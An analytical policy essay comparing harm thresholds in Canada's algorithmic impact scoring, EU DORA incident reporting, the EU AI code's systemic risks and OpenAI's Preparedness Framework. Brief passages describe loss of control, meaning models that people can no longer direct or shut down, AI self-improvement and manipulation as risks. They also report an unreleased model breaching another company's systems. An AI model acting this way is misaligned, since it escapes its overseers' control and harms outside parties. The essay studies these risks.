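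The rest of the score comes from very different subjects. The 20 questions on impact carry up to 52 points and the 16 questions on data carry up to 55, so a system can gain more points for where its information comes from than for everything it might do to people. Reversibility and duration count toward the score, but fairly lightly. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page presented them as the criteria that distinguish the levels. The 2026 page lists them beside the system's context and its data, which describes the scoring more accurately.

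The number of people affected matters less than the welfare case would suggest. The 2025 question is about the proportion of clients the system will apply to, in bands from "0 to 25%" up to "100%". A system that handles all 300 clients of a small programme is therefore in the top band, while one that handles two million of a programme's ten million clients is in the bottom band. The absolute number matters more after launch, because the Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many clients.

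The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that doesn't know whether it could undo a harm should therefore select "reversible". Under the option-value argument, that uncertainty is instead a reason for caution. The EU's draft guidance is closer to that argument, because under it providers should send an initial report when they cannot yet tell whether a disruption is permanent.

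### Scoring an unemployment benefits system

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how a department used an earlier version of the questionnaire to assess a system for Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. When new information about a claim arrives, such as a corrected record from an employer, officers recalculate what the claimant should have received. About 300,000 of these tasks arise every year, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic.

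The department trained a model on past claims to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to run the model on older claims, close the files where it predicted no change, and send the rest to officers. The department scored the system as follows.

| Subject | Points | Answers that produced them |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for automating | 2 | Without the system, service would be late or inefficient |
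| Type of decision | 1 | Social assistance |
| Role of the system | 2 | It supports an officer and does not replace one |
| Reversibility | 1 | "Reversible" |
| Duration | 1 | "Brief" |
| Effects on rights, dignity, health, finances and the environment | 5 | "Little to no impact", five times |
| Data | 18 | Personal information, several sources, links to other IT systems |
| **Total** | **30** | |

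The department also answered "no" when asked whether the clients were particularly vulnerable and whether the stakes were very high, so those questions added no points. The mitigation score of 29 did not lower the system's impact score. The system scored 24 percent of the older questionnaire's maximum of 126 points, just inside Level I. It needed no outside review or notice to claimants.

The answers on reversibility and duration contributed 2 of the 30 points, the lowest possible amount. If each step up the two scales adds one point, answering "difficult to reverse" and saying that some effects might last for months would have raised the total to 33 points, or 26 percent, and put the system in Level II. The strongest answers available, "irreversible" and "perpetual", would have raised it to 36 points, or 29 percent. That is still Level II, although the directive uses those two words to describe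 Level IV.

Whether "reversible" was the right answer depends on who would notice a mistake. The department recognized that the worst case was the model marking a file as unchanged when the claimant was owed more money. An officer can correct that at any time by recalculating the claim. According to the department, the model identified claims with no change at a rate of 90 percent. If that means one in ten of the closed files was wrong, closing 100,000 files would leave 10,000 errors, some of them in the claimants' favor. Officers would catch a few through random checks and would recalculate any file that a claimant asked about. The other underpaid claimants would have to suspect a mistake that nobody had told them about, so their loss might be permanent even though it is legally reversible.

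The assessment doesn't explain how Employment and Social Development Canada would find and repay the people the model had missed. In the form's space for explaining its answers on reversibility and duration, the department wrote a paragraph about reducing the backlog and letting officers concentrate on important cases, which explains why it wanted the system. It gave the same paragraph as the reason for its ratings on rights and on dignity.

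### Who checks the ratings

One assessment can't show how often departments underrate permanence, and systematic evidence is scarce. Under peer review guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025), outside experts examine the assessment and its supporting documents only for projects at Level 2 or higher. A department that rates its system too low can therefore avoid the review most likely to find the error. The Employment Insurance system scored about three points below the threshold for that review.

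Publication is the other check. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges. The 2023 amendments required departments to release their assessments, and the findings of any peer review, before launching a system. A journalist or a claimants' group can therefore find a pasted paragraph, but no one is obliged to answer them.

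The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also wrote a guide to completing the questionnaire, partly to improve the "consistency and quality" of departments' responses, according to its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page. This aim suggests that the answers had been uneven. The team in charge told the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that studied the questionnaire's scoring, that the whole questionnaire was a work in progress.

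*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), a study of a related form of disclosure, gives some reason for doubt. It analyzed all 409 systems in the register of AI uses that the federal government released in November 2025. It found that 86 percent were for internal use, and that the entries described technical functions well but mostly left out human discretion, staff training and the handling of uncertainty. The study did not examine the impact levels, but an outsider would need the missing information to judge whether a harm is reversible, because undoing a wrong decision usually takes an official with the time, training and authority to change it.

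An outside auditor can check more than a reader of published forms can. In Ontario, which has its own AI directive, the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined a service that uses facial recognition to verify people's identity online. The responsible ministry had received test reports from the vendor but had not addressed the gaps in them. A questionnaire that covered only whether testing had taken place could have missed this.

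### Rating each harm instead of the whole system

HUDERIA is a method for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organization separate from the EU. The assessor considers the probability of each possible harm, along with its scale, scope and reversibility, the same three measures as in the UN Guiding Principles. People whom the system may affect are supposed to take part, so they can tell the assessor, for example, that a repayment six months later would come too late to save their tenancies.

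Under HUDERIA, an assessor who finds an irreversible harm to one right can deal with it directly. The main weakness of Canada's scoring system is that a few reassuring answers about data sources can outweigh such a harm. But HUDERIA is less predictable, because it is guidance that governments may adapt and its ratings don't lead to a fixed list of duties. A Canadian department whose score reaches 51 percent knows that a human must make the final decision.

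A proposal posted on an online forum in 2026, the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline, goes back to a yes-or-no test. A harm crosses the baseline if it meets three conditions:

- nobody can return the affected system to a state that works as well as the one before the harm;
- the harm changes trust, credibility or the standing of institutions across many decisions;
- it spreads through networks faster than a central authority can correct it.

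Under the proposal, once a harm crosses the baseline, lawmakers should rely on limits on a system's design instead of penalties afterward. Irreversible harms that remain local would fall under strict liability, and repairable ones under ordinary product safety rules. Job losses from automation that works as intended would be a matter for economic policy. The proposal has had little visible influence. The post presenting it drew no comments, and although a longer paper promises a detailed scoring guide, there is no sign that any government has used it.

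The proposal's sorting of harms is still a useful contrast, because permanence determines what kind of law applies and not just how many precautions a department takes. But a harm must meet all three conditions, which excludes some very serious losses. Suppose an AI system destroyed a country's only land registry and its backups. Nobody could restore the records, and every sale and mortgage would become doubtful, yet the damage would not spread through a network. The baseline of strict liability would therefore apply, and owners would be compensated afterwards for a loss that the proposal itself treats as irreparable.

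### Degrees of permanence, rated by the department itself

A graded scale describes harms between the extremes much better than a yes-or-no test does. Most harms from public decisions are neither trivial to undo nor beyond repair, and a department can accurately call them "difficult to reverse". Misclassifying a harm also has less serious consequences. A department that confuses "difficult to reverse" with "irreversible" is off by one level, while a company that makes the same mistake may wrongly conclude that the EU infrastructure clause doesn't require it to report anything. Departments can also apply the scale while they are still designing a system, such as one for benefits, because they can estimate how long a correction would take even though they can't know whether any particular error will prove permanent.

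Each step up the scale adds requirements for the department: first an outside reviewer, then final decisions by officers and the deputy head's approval, then a second reviewer and the Treasury Board's approval. A team whose project exists to clear a backlog therefore has an obvious reason to find the harm brief and reversible. American budget officials dealt with a similar conflict of interest by requiring agencies to classify any data breach affecting 100,000 or more people as major. Permanence is harder to count, but a department could replace part of its opinion with records of how many errors of the same kind it found last year, how long it took to correct them, and how many it discovered only because a client complained.

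The Secretariat could also make an answer of "irreversible" enough on its own to trigger Level III and its requirement for a human decision. Departments would then have more reason to choose "difficult to reverse" instead, so the change would work only if someone outside the department checked the answer. It would be simpler to reverse the rule on unknown answers, so that a department that didn't know whether it could undo a harm would have to find out or accept the duties that go with the worst case.

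## Counting affected people in EU financial incident rules

Canada's questionnaire gives little weight to the number of people affected, whereas EU financial regulation sets thresholds for it that a bank can check against its own records during a failure. Since January 17, 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required 20 types of financial company, including banks, insurers and payment firms, to report to a supervisor every "major" incident affecting their information and communication technology (ICT). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds.

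### How an incident becomes "major"

An incident must first affect a critical service. It is then major if it meets at least two of the following six thresholds.

| Criterion | Any one of these is enough to meet the threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients, financial counterparts and transactions | More than 10% of the clients using the service; more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of the counterparts involved in the service; more than 10% of average daily transactions, by number or by value; any client or counterpart that matters particularly to the firm's business or to the market |
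| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints from different clients or counterparts; actual or likely failure to meet regulatory requirements; actual or likely loss of clients or counterparts, with a material effect on the business |
| Duration | More than 24 hours in total; more than 2 hours of downtime in ICT services that support a critical or important function |
| Geographical spread | An impact in two or more member states |
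| Data losses | Harm to the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data that damages the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses that exceed €100,000 or are likely to |

An incident is major without meeting any other threshold in one case, when an intruder maliciously gains access to the firm's systems and data losses may result.

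The number of clients affected is never enough on its own to make an incident major. A bank that cuts off 15 percent of its clients (300,000 people) exceeds both the percentage and the absolute limit for clients, but meets only one threshold because both limits belong to the same criterion.

The critical-service condition excludes very little. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby group for large banks, asked whether an incident had to satisfy all three parts of the condition's definition. According to *Critical Services Affected*, an official answer from the European Banking Authority and its two sister authorities, any one part is enough, and one of them covers any financial service that needs authorization. AFME had warned that on this reading almost every incident at a regulated firm would be major. That overstates the problem, because the incident must still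 meet two thresholds, but whether an incident at a regulated firm is major then depends almost entirely on those thresholds.

### Adding up repeated incidents

DORA also treats incidents that are too small to be major on their own as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the test. Firms must check for such patterns every month, though the smallest are exempt.

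Suppose a bank has two million online customers, and the same software bug locks out 40,000 of them in March, 35,000 in May and 30,000 in June, for three hours each time. Each lockout meets the downtime threshold but not the client threshold. Together they affect 105,000 customers, so the bank must report them, in aggregated form under a 2025 regulation that Springlex (2025) reproduces. The classification rules don't settle whether a customer locked out twice counts once or twice, which could decide whether this bank has to report.

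California's single-incident condition would rule out adding incidents together in this way. The ARCH Act goes further than DORA by adding up deaths from unrelated accidents. DORA's requirement of a common cause seems a reasonable middle course, since a shared cause gives the firm something to fix.

### A fraud filter locks out 120,000 customers

Suppose a bank with three million online customers, all in one country, updates its AI fraud-detection system. The new version mistakes ordinary payments for theft and locks 120,000 people out of their accounts for 30 hours. Nobody is hurt, and the bank estimates its costs at €40,000.

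The lockout is an incident even if a badly tuned filter doesn't compromise the "security" of the bank's systems, which the definition of an ICT-related incident requires. DORA separately covers events at banks that harm payment services, "whether ICT-related or not", and the lockout does this because customers can't pay from accounts they can't open.

The service is critical because banks need authorization to provide it. The 120,000 affected customers exceed the fixed threshold of 100,000, although they are only 4 percent of the total and so don't meet the 10 percent threshold. The lockout also meets the duration threshold because it lasted 30 hours and involved more than two hours of downtime, either of which would be enough. The bank must report the lockout because it meets two thresholds.

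The other thresholds hardly matter. There was no intruder, and the lockout had no effect abroad. The costs are below the €100,000 threshold, but compensation counts towards them, so a goodwill payment of one euro per customer would take the bank over it. Complaints would almost certainly meet the reputation threshold. If engineers had fixed the filter after 90 minutes, the lockout would not have met the duration threshold, but it would probably still have been major because the complaints could have taken the place of duration.

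The bank can establish all this quickly. If the lockout starts at 8 a.m. on Monday, downtime passes two hours at 10 a.m., and the bank can count the blocked accounts from the filter's log. A bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the bank classifies the lockout as major at 11 a.m., it must notify the supervisor by 3 p.m., almost a day before the last customers regain access. The bank then files a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final one within a month of that.

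### Why a bank can count

A bank knows who its clients are and can usually tell whether a service is available, which makes affected clients easier to count. An affected client is anyone who couldn't use the service or whom the incident "adversely impacted", so a service that stays open but produces wrong results can still have affected clients. All two million people in the welfare case would count under this definition, even though the benefits office never closed.

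Bankenverband (2023), the association of Germany's private banks, objected that affected customers are difficult to estimate and that transaction counts are much more accurate. If a banking app fails for three hours on a Sunday night, for example, the bank knows who its customers are but not which of them tried to log in. The regulation lets firms estimate the number from a comparable period, such as the previous Sunday. Firms then replace the estimates with actual figures in the final report.

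Such estimates are tolerable because crossing the threshold only triggers a duty to report. If a bank estimates that 110,000 people were affected when the real number was 95,000, it files a report it didn't need to file.

The count also covers only harm from incidents that affect the firm's services. Germany's financial regulator asked about phishing, in which criminals trick customers into revealing their passwords. Under the EBA's *Classification of phishing-attacks as a reportable major ICT-related incident*, a phishing attack on customers in their private lives is not an incident unless it affects those services, no matter how many customers lose money.

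### The first year of reports

Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to the *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) by the EU's three financial supervisory authorities (the ESAs). This count excludes about 15 percent of the incidents notified, because firms had not filed final reports on them by early February 2026. Banks accounted for more than 60 percent of the total and payment firms for another 16 percent.

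Almost 60 percent of the major incidents affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none. In about half, firms reported costs of less than €1,000 or none, although the ESAs suspect that some firms wrongly left out staff time.

AFME had predicted something like this. In its response to the draft thresholds, AFME called "substantial overreporting" almost inevitable, especially under the rule on recurring incidents. After two quarters of experience, AFME's *DORA Incident Reporting* (2025) complained that some national authorities were telling banks that the incidents they had reported weren't major, and asked for the recurring-incident rule to be abolished. A year later, AFME's *DORA Incident Reporting* (2026) described the classification as "only loosely aligned with actual impact". It also pointed out that banks have to assess every incident, including those they end up not reporting. (It gives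 the average of 0.18 reports as a monthly figure, which overstates the burden twelvefold.)

AFME represents the firms that file the incident reports, but the low client numbers lend its complaint some support, though they don't prove it. An incident that cuts off only 900 clients still affects 18 percent of the clients at a firm with 5,000, and a supervisor may well want to know about a fault that a bank contained before customers noticed.

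In its two later papers, AFME objects to the thresholds for downtime, cost and geographical spread, but does not ask for the client count to be removed. Banks must report an incident that meets any two thresholds, and an international bank can meet two of these three with a weekend outage that no client notices. Making the client threshold compulsory for accidental faults would remove many such reports, but also some early warnings.

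The thresholds don't seem likely to change soon. PensionsEurope (2025), which represents pension funds, has also asked for simpler reporting, but according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the EU's proposals to simplify its digital rules mainly concern the channel through which firms report. AFME is looking to a review of DORA in 2027.

### Fixed counts and percentages

DORA's two client figures are alternatives, so whichever is lower for a given service decides the matter. They are equal at one million clients.

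| Clients using the service | 10% of clients | 100,000 as a share of clients | Figure that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2,000 | More than all of them | Percentage |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 10% | Both |
| 20 million | 2 million | 0.5% | Fixed count |
| 1 billion | 100 million | 0.01% | Fixed count |

The percentage measures how badly a service has failed, and the fixed count measures how many people the failure affected. The percentage is useful for small providers, whose worst failures would never affect 100,000 people. It is too lenient for large providers, because losing access to money is no easier for a customer whose bank has 20 million other customers. The European Commission added the fixed count mainly for large firms, to catch incidents that affect many people but only a small share of clients.

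Both figures work badly for a chatbot with a billion users. If a fault hides the saved conversations of one user in 5,000 for three hours, it affects 200,000 people, twice the fixed threshold. But under a 10 percent rule alone, the developer could cut off 90 million people without having to report it. A percentage rule also becomes more lenient as a developer grows, so one that goes from 100 million users to a billion can affect ten times as many people before it has to report.

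*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The number of people is five times DORA's fixed threshold, but the share of users is less than a hundredth of its percentage threshold, so the two measures can give opposite results. Because some users show these risk factors at any given time, the fixed threshold would be exceeded every week even if nothing new had happened.

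### Who would count for an AI developer?

Gomez and colleagues present DORA's thresholds as a middle way between the vague terms of the EU AI Act and the very high numbers in California's SB 53. As an example of what SB 53 misses, they give a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 users. A financial firm would have to report such a breach under DORA because of the intrusion, not the number of users affected. Ten thousand affected users would exceed DORA's client threshold only if the service had fewer than 100,000 users.

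The larger difficulty is that the AI developer often has no list of affected people to count, which is also a problem under the EU's "large scale" test. When a software company builds a hospital's triage tool on another company's model, the model's developer sees requests from the software company's account but not the patients they concern.

Finance has a version of this problem, since almost a third of the major incidents in 2025 began with a failure at another company, such as an ICT supplier. Each financial firm judges the incident by its own clients. Suppose one supplier's fault affects 5 percent of the clients at each of 40 banks with 800,000 clients each. Each bank counts 40,000 people, which is below both client thresholds, although the fault has reached 1.6 million. If thousands of companies use an AI model, someone would have to add up those companies' counts, and only the developer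 or a regulator could do that.

Many of the people AI harms are not its users. DORA counts clients and the beneficiaries named in their contracts. Applied to AI, that rule would leave out a job applicant whom an employer's system rejects, or a woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image. A law could include the applicant by counting everyone the system made a decision about, and the employer would have those records. No similar list exists for the fake image. The developer can count the images its model produced but cannot easily count the people in them, and there is no obvious total from which to calculate a percentage.

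### A minimum depth of harm

A headcount also needs a minimum severity of harm. Otherwise, someone whose name was misspelled would count the same as someone who missed out on benefits. California's threshold of fifty casualties sets this minimum very high, since it counts only the dead and the seriously injured. DORA sets it much lower, counting any client who lost the service or suffered some adverse effect. The second threshold, often duration, usually adds some evidence that the incident mattered.

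The duration of an AI incident is a poor measure of how severely it affects each person. A model can give a dangerous answer about medication in two seconds, while a chatbot can write bad poems for a week without harming anyone. Multiplying people by time, as US telephone regulators do, doesn't solve this. A one-second delay for a billion users comes to 16.7 million user-minutes, more than 18 times the reporting threshold for telephone outages. Such a delay would not be reportable under the telephone rule only because an outage must also last at least 30 minutes.

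A better reporting threshold for AI would be based on the loss itself. A law could count people who, because of an AI system's error, went more than 24 hours without money, medical care or a public service they were entitled to, and require a report when the count exceeds 100,000. The fraud filter and the welfare case would both qualify, but the hidden chatbot conversations would not. The threshold could be lower for more serious losses, perhaps 1,000 people for a week without necessary medicine. The bank or the welfare agency would have to do the counting, and the law would also have to require it to tell the developer, whose other customers may be running the same model.

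## Irreversibility and reach in choosing which frontier risks to manage

Before releasing a new AI model, its developer has to decide which of the many harms the model might do deserve tests and safeguards, when there are no affected people to count yet. Two documents use the breadth or permanence of harm as criteria for that choice. The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers of the most capable models can find the risks that the AI Act obliges them to manage. The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do about them.

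### Reach in the EU definition

Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

1. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects, real or foreseeable, on people's health, safety or fundamental rights, on public security, or on "the society as a whole".
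3. It can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build on one another's products.

The condition on market impact can cover harms that injure nobody. The impact can come from either the models' reach or their negative effects, so a risk can qualify because of how widely people use the models. Some harm must still be possible, because the Act defines "risk" by the probability and severity of harm. The condition refers to the market because the Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate the single market. Even the loss of a free election must therefore count as an impact on the market, though regulators will presumably interpret that phrase broadly.

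The definition gives no number of people. When the Commission considers whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, however, Annex XIII of the Act requires it to presume a high impact through reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A developer can count these users from its customer accounts, but their number is a poor guide to how many people the model affects. A welfare agency with two million claimants and a small bakery each count as one business user.

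The requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities excludes many risks. In a statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting call this requirement the core of the definition and say they wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. The error in the welfare case affected two million people, but older software can also misread a rule change, so a developer could conclude that the risk isn't specific to frontier models. That conclusion might be wrong, since an agency may hand its eligibility checks to a model only because the newest models seem good enough to do them.

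### From five types of risk to four compulsory ones

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) starts from a much broader set of harms. Its Appendix 1 names five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Developers must draw on a list of examples that includes public mental health, discrimination, economic security, democratic processes, concentration of power and intimate images made or shared without consent. The list covers most of the subjects in S. 2938's erosion clause, and also the woman in a fake sexual image, whom counting clients would leave out.

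The appendix then describes the nature of a systemic risk through nine characteristics. The three "essential" ones repeat the conditions in the Act. The six "contributing" ones include breadth and permanence, and most of the six fit the welfare case.

| Contributing characteristic | Meaning | The welfare case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows with a model's capabilities, or may appear at the frontier | Doubtful |
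| Reach-dependent | The risk grows with the model's reach | Yes, with every agency that uses the model |
| High velocity | The harm can happen quickly, perhaps before anyone can limit it | Yes, payments stop at once |
| Compounding or cascading | The risk can trigger chain reactions or other systemic risks | Partly, through missed rent and evictions |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Lasting changes that take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate", or are permanent | Mostly no, because the agency paid what it owed |
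| Asymmetric impact | A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm | Yes, one misread rule affected two million people |

The wording on reversal, unlike the Act's definition of a serious incident, expressly includes very slow repairs, so a substation that takes four years to replace clearly qualifies.

The contributing characteristics are factors to weigh, and Samwald and colleagues don't specify how many of them a risk needs to count as systemic or how much each one counts. Difficulty of reversal can therefore help put a risk on a developer's list, but a risk that is easy to reverse can still be systemic. A permanent harm that older models could cause just as easily stays off the list because it lacks an essential characteristic.

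The drafters also applied these considerations themselves, and named four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of people's behavior or beliefs.

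None of the four risks has a threshold in deaths or dollars. The description of manipulation refers to breadth, covering the targeting of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". A campaign aimed at one finance minister can therefore count, as can one aimed at ten million voters. The first draft of the code, in November 2024, also listed large-scale discrimination. In the final text, discrimination is only one of the examples that developers must consider.

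Under Measure 2.1 of the code, a developer must also consider risks beyond the compulsory four. It first lists those that its model could pose and that might be systemic, using the five types, outside research, incident reports and any relevant information from the AI Office. It then analyzes their nature and sources, including the number of businesses and people using the model, and decides which are systemic. Only those require the same work as the compulsory four, which includes writing scenarios, evaluating the model, estimating the risk and deciding whether it is acceptable.

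A developer therefore has a reason to keep the list short. The AI Office can object, because following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, but it would have to argue that an impact was "significant" without any figure to support it. It doesn't have to argue this for the four named risks, so that part of the code is much easier to enforce. Developers at least have time for these judgments, because they make them before a release rather than within two days of an incident.

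### OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability, meaning that it tests for it regularly and prepares safeguards, only if the resulting risk meets all five of these criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
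3. Severe: the harm would be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: the severe harms are "immediately felt", or are inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy them.

These criteria date from April 2025 and appear to still be in force. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to develop the framework further. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewrite was under way. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still covers the same three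 tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

The severity threshold is far higher than California's. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people, that is 40 times the state's figure of 50, and $200 billion is 200 times the state's $1 billion. In the welfare case, the agency would have to withhold $600 a month from each of two million households for almost 14 years to reach $200 billion.

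The fifth criterion adds the condition that a harm must either be sudden or have no feasible remedy. A sudden harm meets this condition even if it can be repaired, as engineers might repair a power grid after a cyberattack. The condition excludes harms that build up slowly and could still be corrected.

In OpenAI's sense, a harm is irremediable if nobody can prevent the rest of it once it has begun, which is different from being permanent. Suppose a terrorist uses a model to make a new virus, and 5,000 people die over the following months. Hardly anyone dies on the first day, but the harm is irremediable because nobody can prevent the later deaths without a vaccine or a treatment. Now suppose a popular medical model recommends slightly too much of a blood thinner, and 5,000 patients die over five years. Each death is just as permanent, but the developer can correct the error once somebody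 notices it and prevent further deaths, so the harm is neither sudden nor irremediable.

That reading treats the model's bad advice as the "outcome" in the dosing case. If the outcome is instead each patient's death, the harm is immediate and the criterion excludes nothing. OpenAI doesn't define "outcome", but it presumably means the event that starts the harm, because otherwise the criterion would never exclude a risk of death.

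A sound reason for treating slow, correctable harms differently is that a company can release a model, watch what happens and change course. This is the option-value argument for reversible decisions, and it holds only if somebody notices the harm and acts. Five thousand deaths over five years is fewer than three a day, and if they are spread over thousands of hospitals, no single hospital would see a pattern. A feasible remedy also doesn't help if nobody with the power to use it wants to.

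Speed and permanence are also not enough for OpenAI to track a risk. A nuclear attack would be severe and sudden, but OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a lower list, its "Research Categories", because it can't fully study nuclear weapons work outside a classified setting. The company was more flexible about AI self-improvement, which it tracked as a "potentially irremediable" risk with severe, hard-to-predict consequences, without explaining how thousands of people would die.

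If a model reaches the "High" level in a category that OpenAI tracks, the company must have adequate safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, it also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at the Critical level, for cybersecurity. Preliminary evidence that the model had reached this level, together with the Hugging Face breach, had already led the company to pause some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Under the framework, a test showing that a model was dangerously persuasive could not have led to such a pause, because persuasion is not a tracked category.

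### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion. A model would have reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. The 2025 version removed persuasion from the tracked list and didn't move it to the Research Categories.

OpenAI gave several reasons for excluding persuasion. It already prohibits people from using its products to manipulate political views, and it investigates misuse such as influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and said it supports state laws on labeling the origin of AI-generated content. Finally, it said persuasion did not "fit the criteria for inclusion". Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring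 how people use its models after release.

OpenAI didn't specify which of the five criteria persuasion fails. Severity seems the most likely, because a stolen election may kill nobody and has no market price. Measurement could also be a problem. OpenAI had been testing persuasion, and in 2024 it rated GPT-4o and o1 a "medium" risk in that category, but how well a model changes opinions in a test doesn't show how much damage it would do in an election.

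The criterion on speed and remedy would exclude only some kinds of manipulation. A chatbot that nudged millions of users towards one party over several years would act too slowly to meet it, unless nobody could undo the result. Romania's experience suggests that a remedy is sometimes possible. Its constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence reports of a covert social media campaign, and the country voted again in May 2025. But the court acted within two weeks of the vote. If the evidence had emerged two years into a president's term, a new election would have been much harder to arrange. Unlike repairing a crashed payment system, remedying manipulation also needs public support, and voters whose beliefs a model has changed may see no mistake to correct.

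In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that much of the problem requires a response from society, but denied that this excuses the company. He pointed to the old Critical threshold, and he seems right about a model that extreme, which could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest. Labels on AI-generated content would do little to protect people from such a model, and a company would want to know about this ability before release. The case for tracking is weaker for ordinary political messaging, where the harm depends mostly on who runs the campaign and how many people it reaches.

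Google DeepMind avoided setting a numerical threshold for severe harm. Its 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats the permanent destruction of humanity as clearly severe and leaves society to decide which lesser harms count. It is fair to leave that decision to society, but DeepMind still has to choose which capabilities to test, so in practice it sets a threshold itself. An open threshold makes it easier to add a risk. Because DeepMind had set no figure, it could add harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 without showing that manipulation could kill thousands of people.

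### Manipulation on one list but not the other

OpenAI has since had to deal with manipulation again. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both the public summary of its safety framework under the EU code and its published plan under California's SB 53. The document covers the code's four compulsory risk categories, including harmful manipulation, and no others. The EU's open-ended search for other systemic risks has therefore added none to OpenAI's public list. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, continues alongside the new document.

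| Risk | EU code | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen | Compulsory | Tracked |
| Nuclear weapons | Compulsory | Research Category |
| AI that rapidly improves itself | Compulsory, as a cause of loss of control | Tracked |
| Political manipulation of large populations | Compulsory | Not tracked |
| Damage to public mental health over years | Developer decides | Not tracked |

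The code and OpenAI's framework both consider how quickly a harm occurs and how hard it is to reverse. The code weighs these as separate factors, so either can strengthen the case for including a risk, but a slow, correctable harm can still qualify because of its reach or its effects on people's rights. OpenAI's framework requires at least one of the two, so it excludes a harm that is neither fast nor hard to reverse, however many people it affects.

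In practice the difference is smaller than it looks in the table. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It has defined levels of risk for the other three categories but not for manipulation, and it argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The EU code calls for model evaluations of every systemic risk a developer identifies. The AI Office receives an unredacted version of each developer's framework, so it may know more than the public about OpenAI's plans. It will have to decide whether an exploratory approach is enough.

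California can fine a developer that departs from its published plan, but a fine over manipulation seems very unlikely. The state's list of conduct doesn't include manipulation as such, and OpenAI's plan contains no manipulation test that a model could fail or level of manipulation risk that it could exceed.

OpenAI's preference for monitoring would be more convincing if the company committed in advance to acting on a specific result. For example, it could survey a sample of users every three months and commit to restricting a model if those users' political opinions moved towards the model's answers by more than a set amount. The survey would also have to include similar people who don't use the model, because opinions change for other reasons.

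## Testing the criteria on real AI incidents

OpenAI and the drafters of the EU code wrote their criteria for possible future harms, but by 2026 enough AI incidents had been documented to test criteria on real ones. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for deciding when an AI incident calls for a response from several countries and applies them to ten cases. Their shorter version, written for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, adds a finding about harms that have no clear beginning or end.

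### Eight criteria and three outcomes

The researchers began with 27 candidate criteria from AI laws, incident databases and the emergency rules of other fields, such as public health and nuclear safety. They kept a candidate if it mattered to the decision, had a precedent, and was something an official could judge from the information likely to be at hand. Eight remained, and assessors apply them in this order:

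1. Causation: whether AI helped to cause the harm.
2. Scope: whether the incident belongs to a field that governments have chosen to leave out, such as military use.
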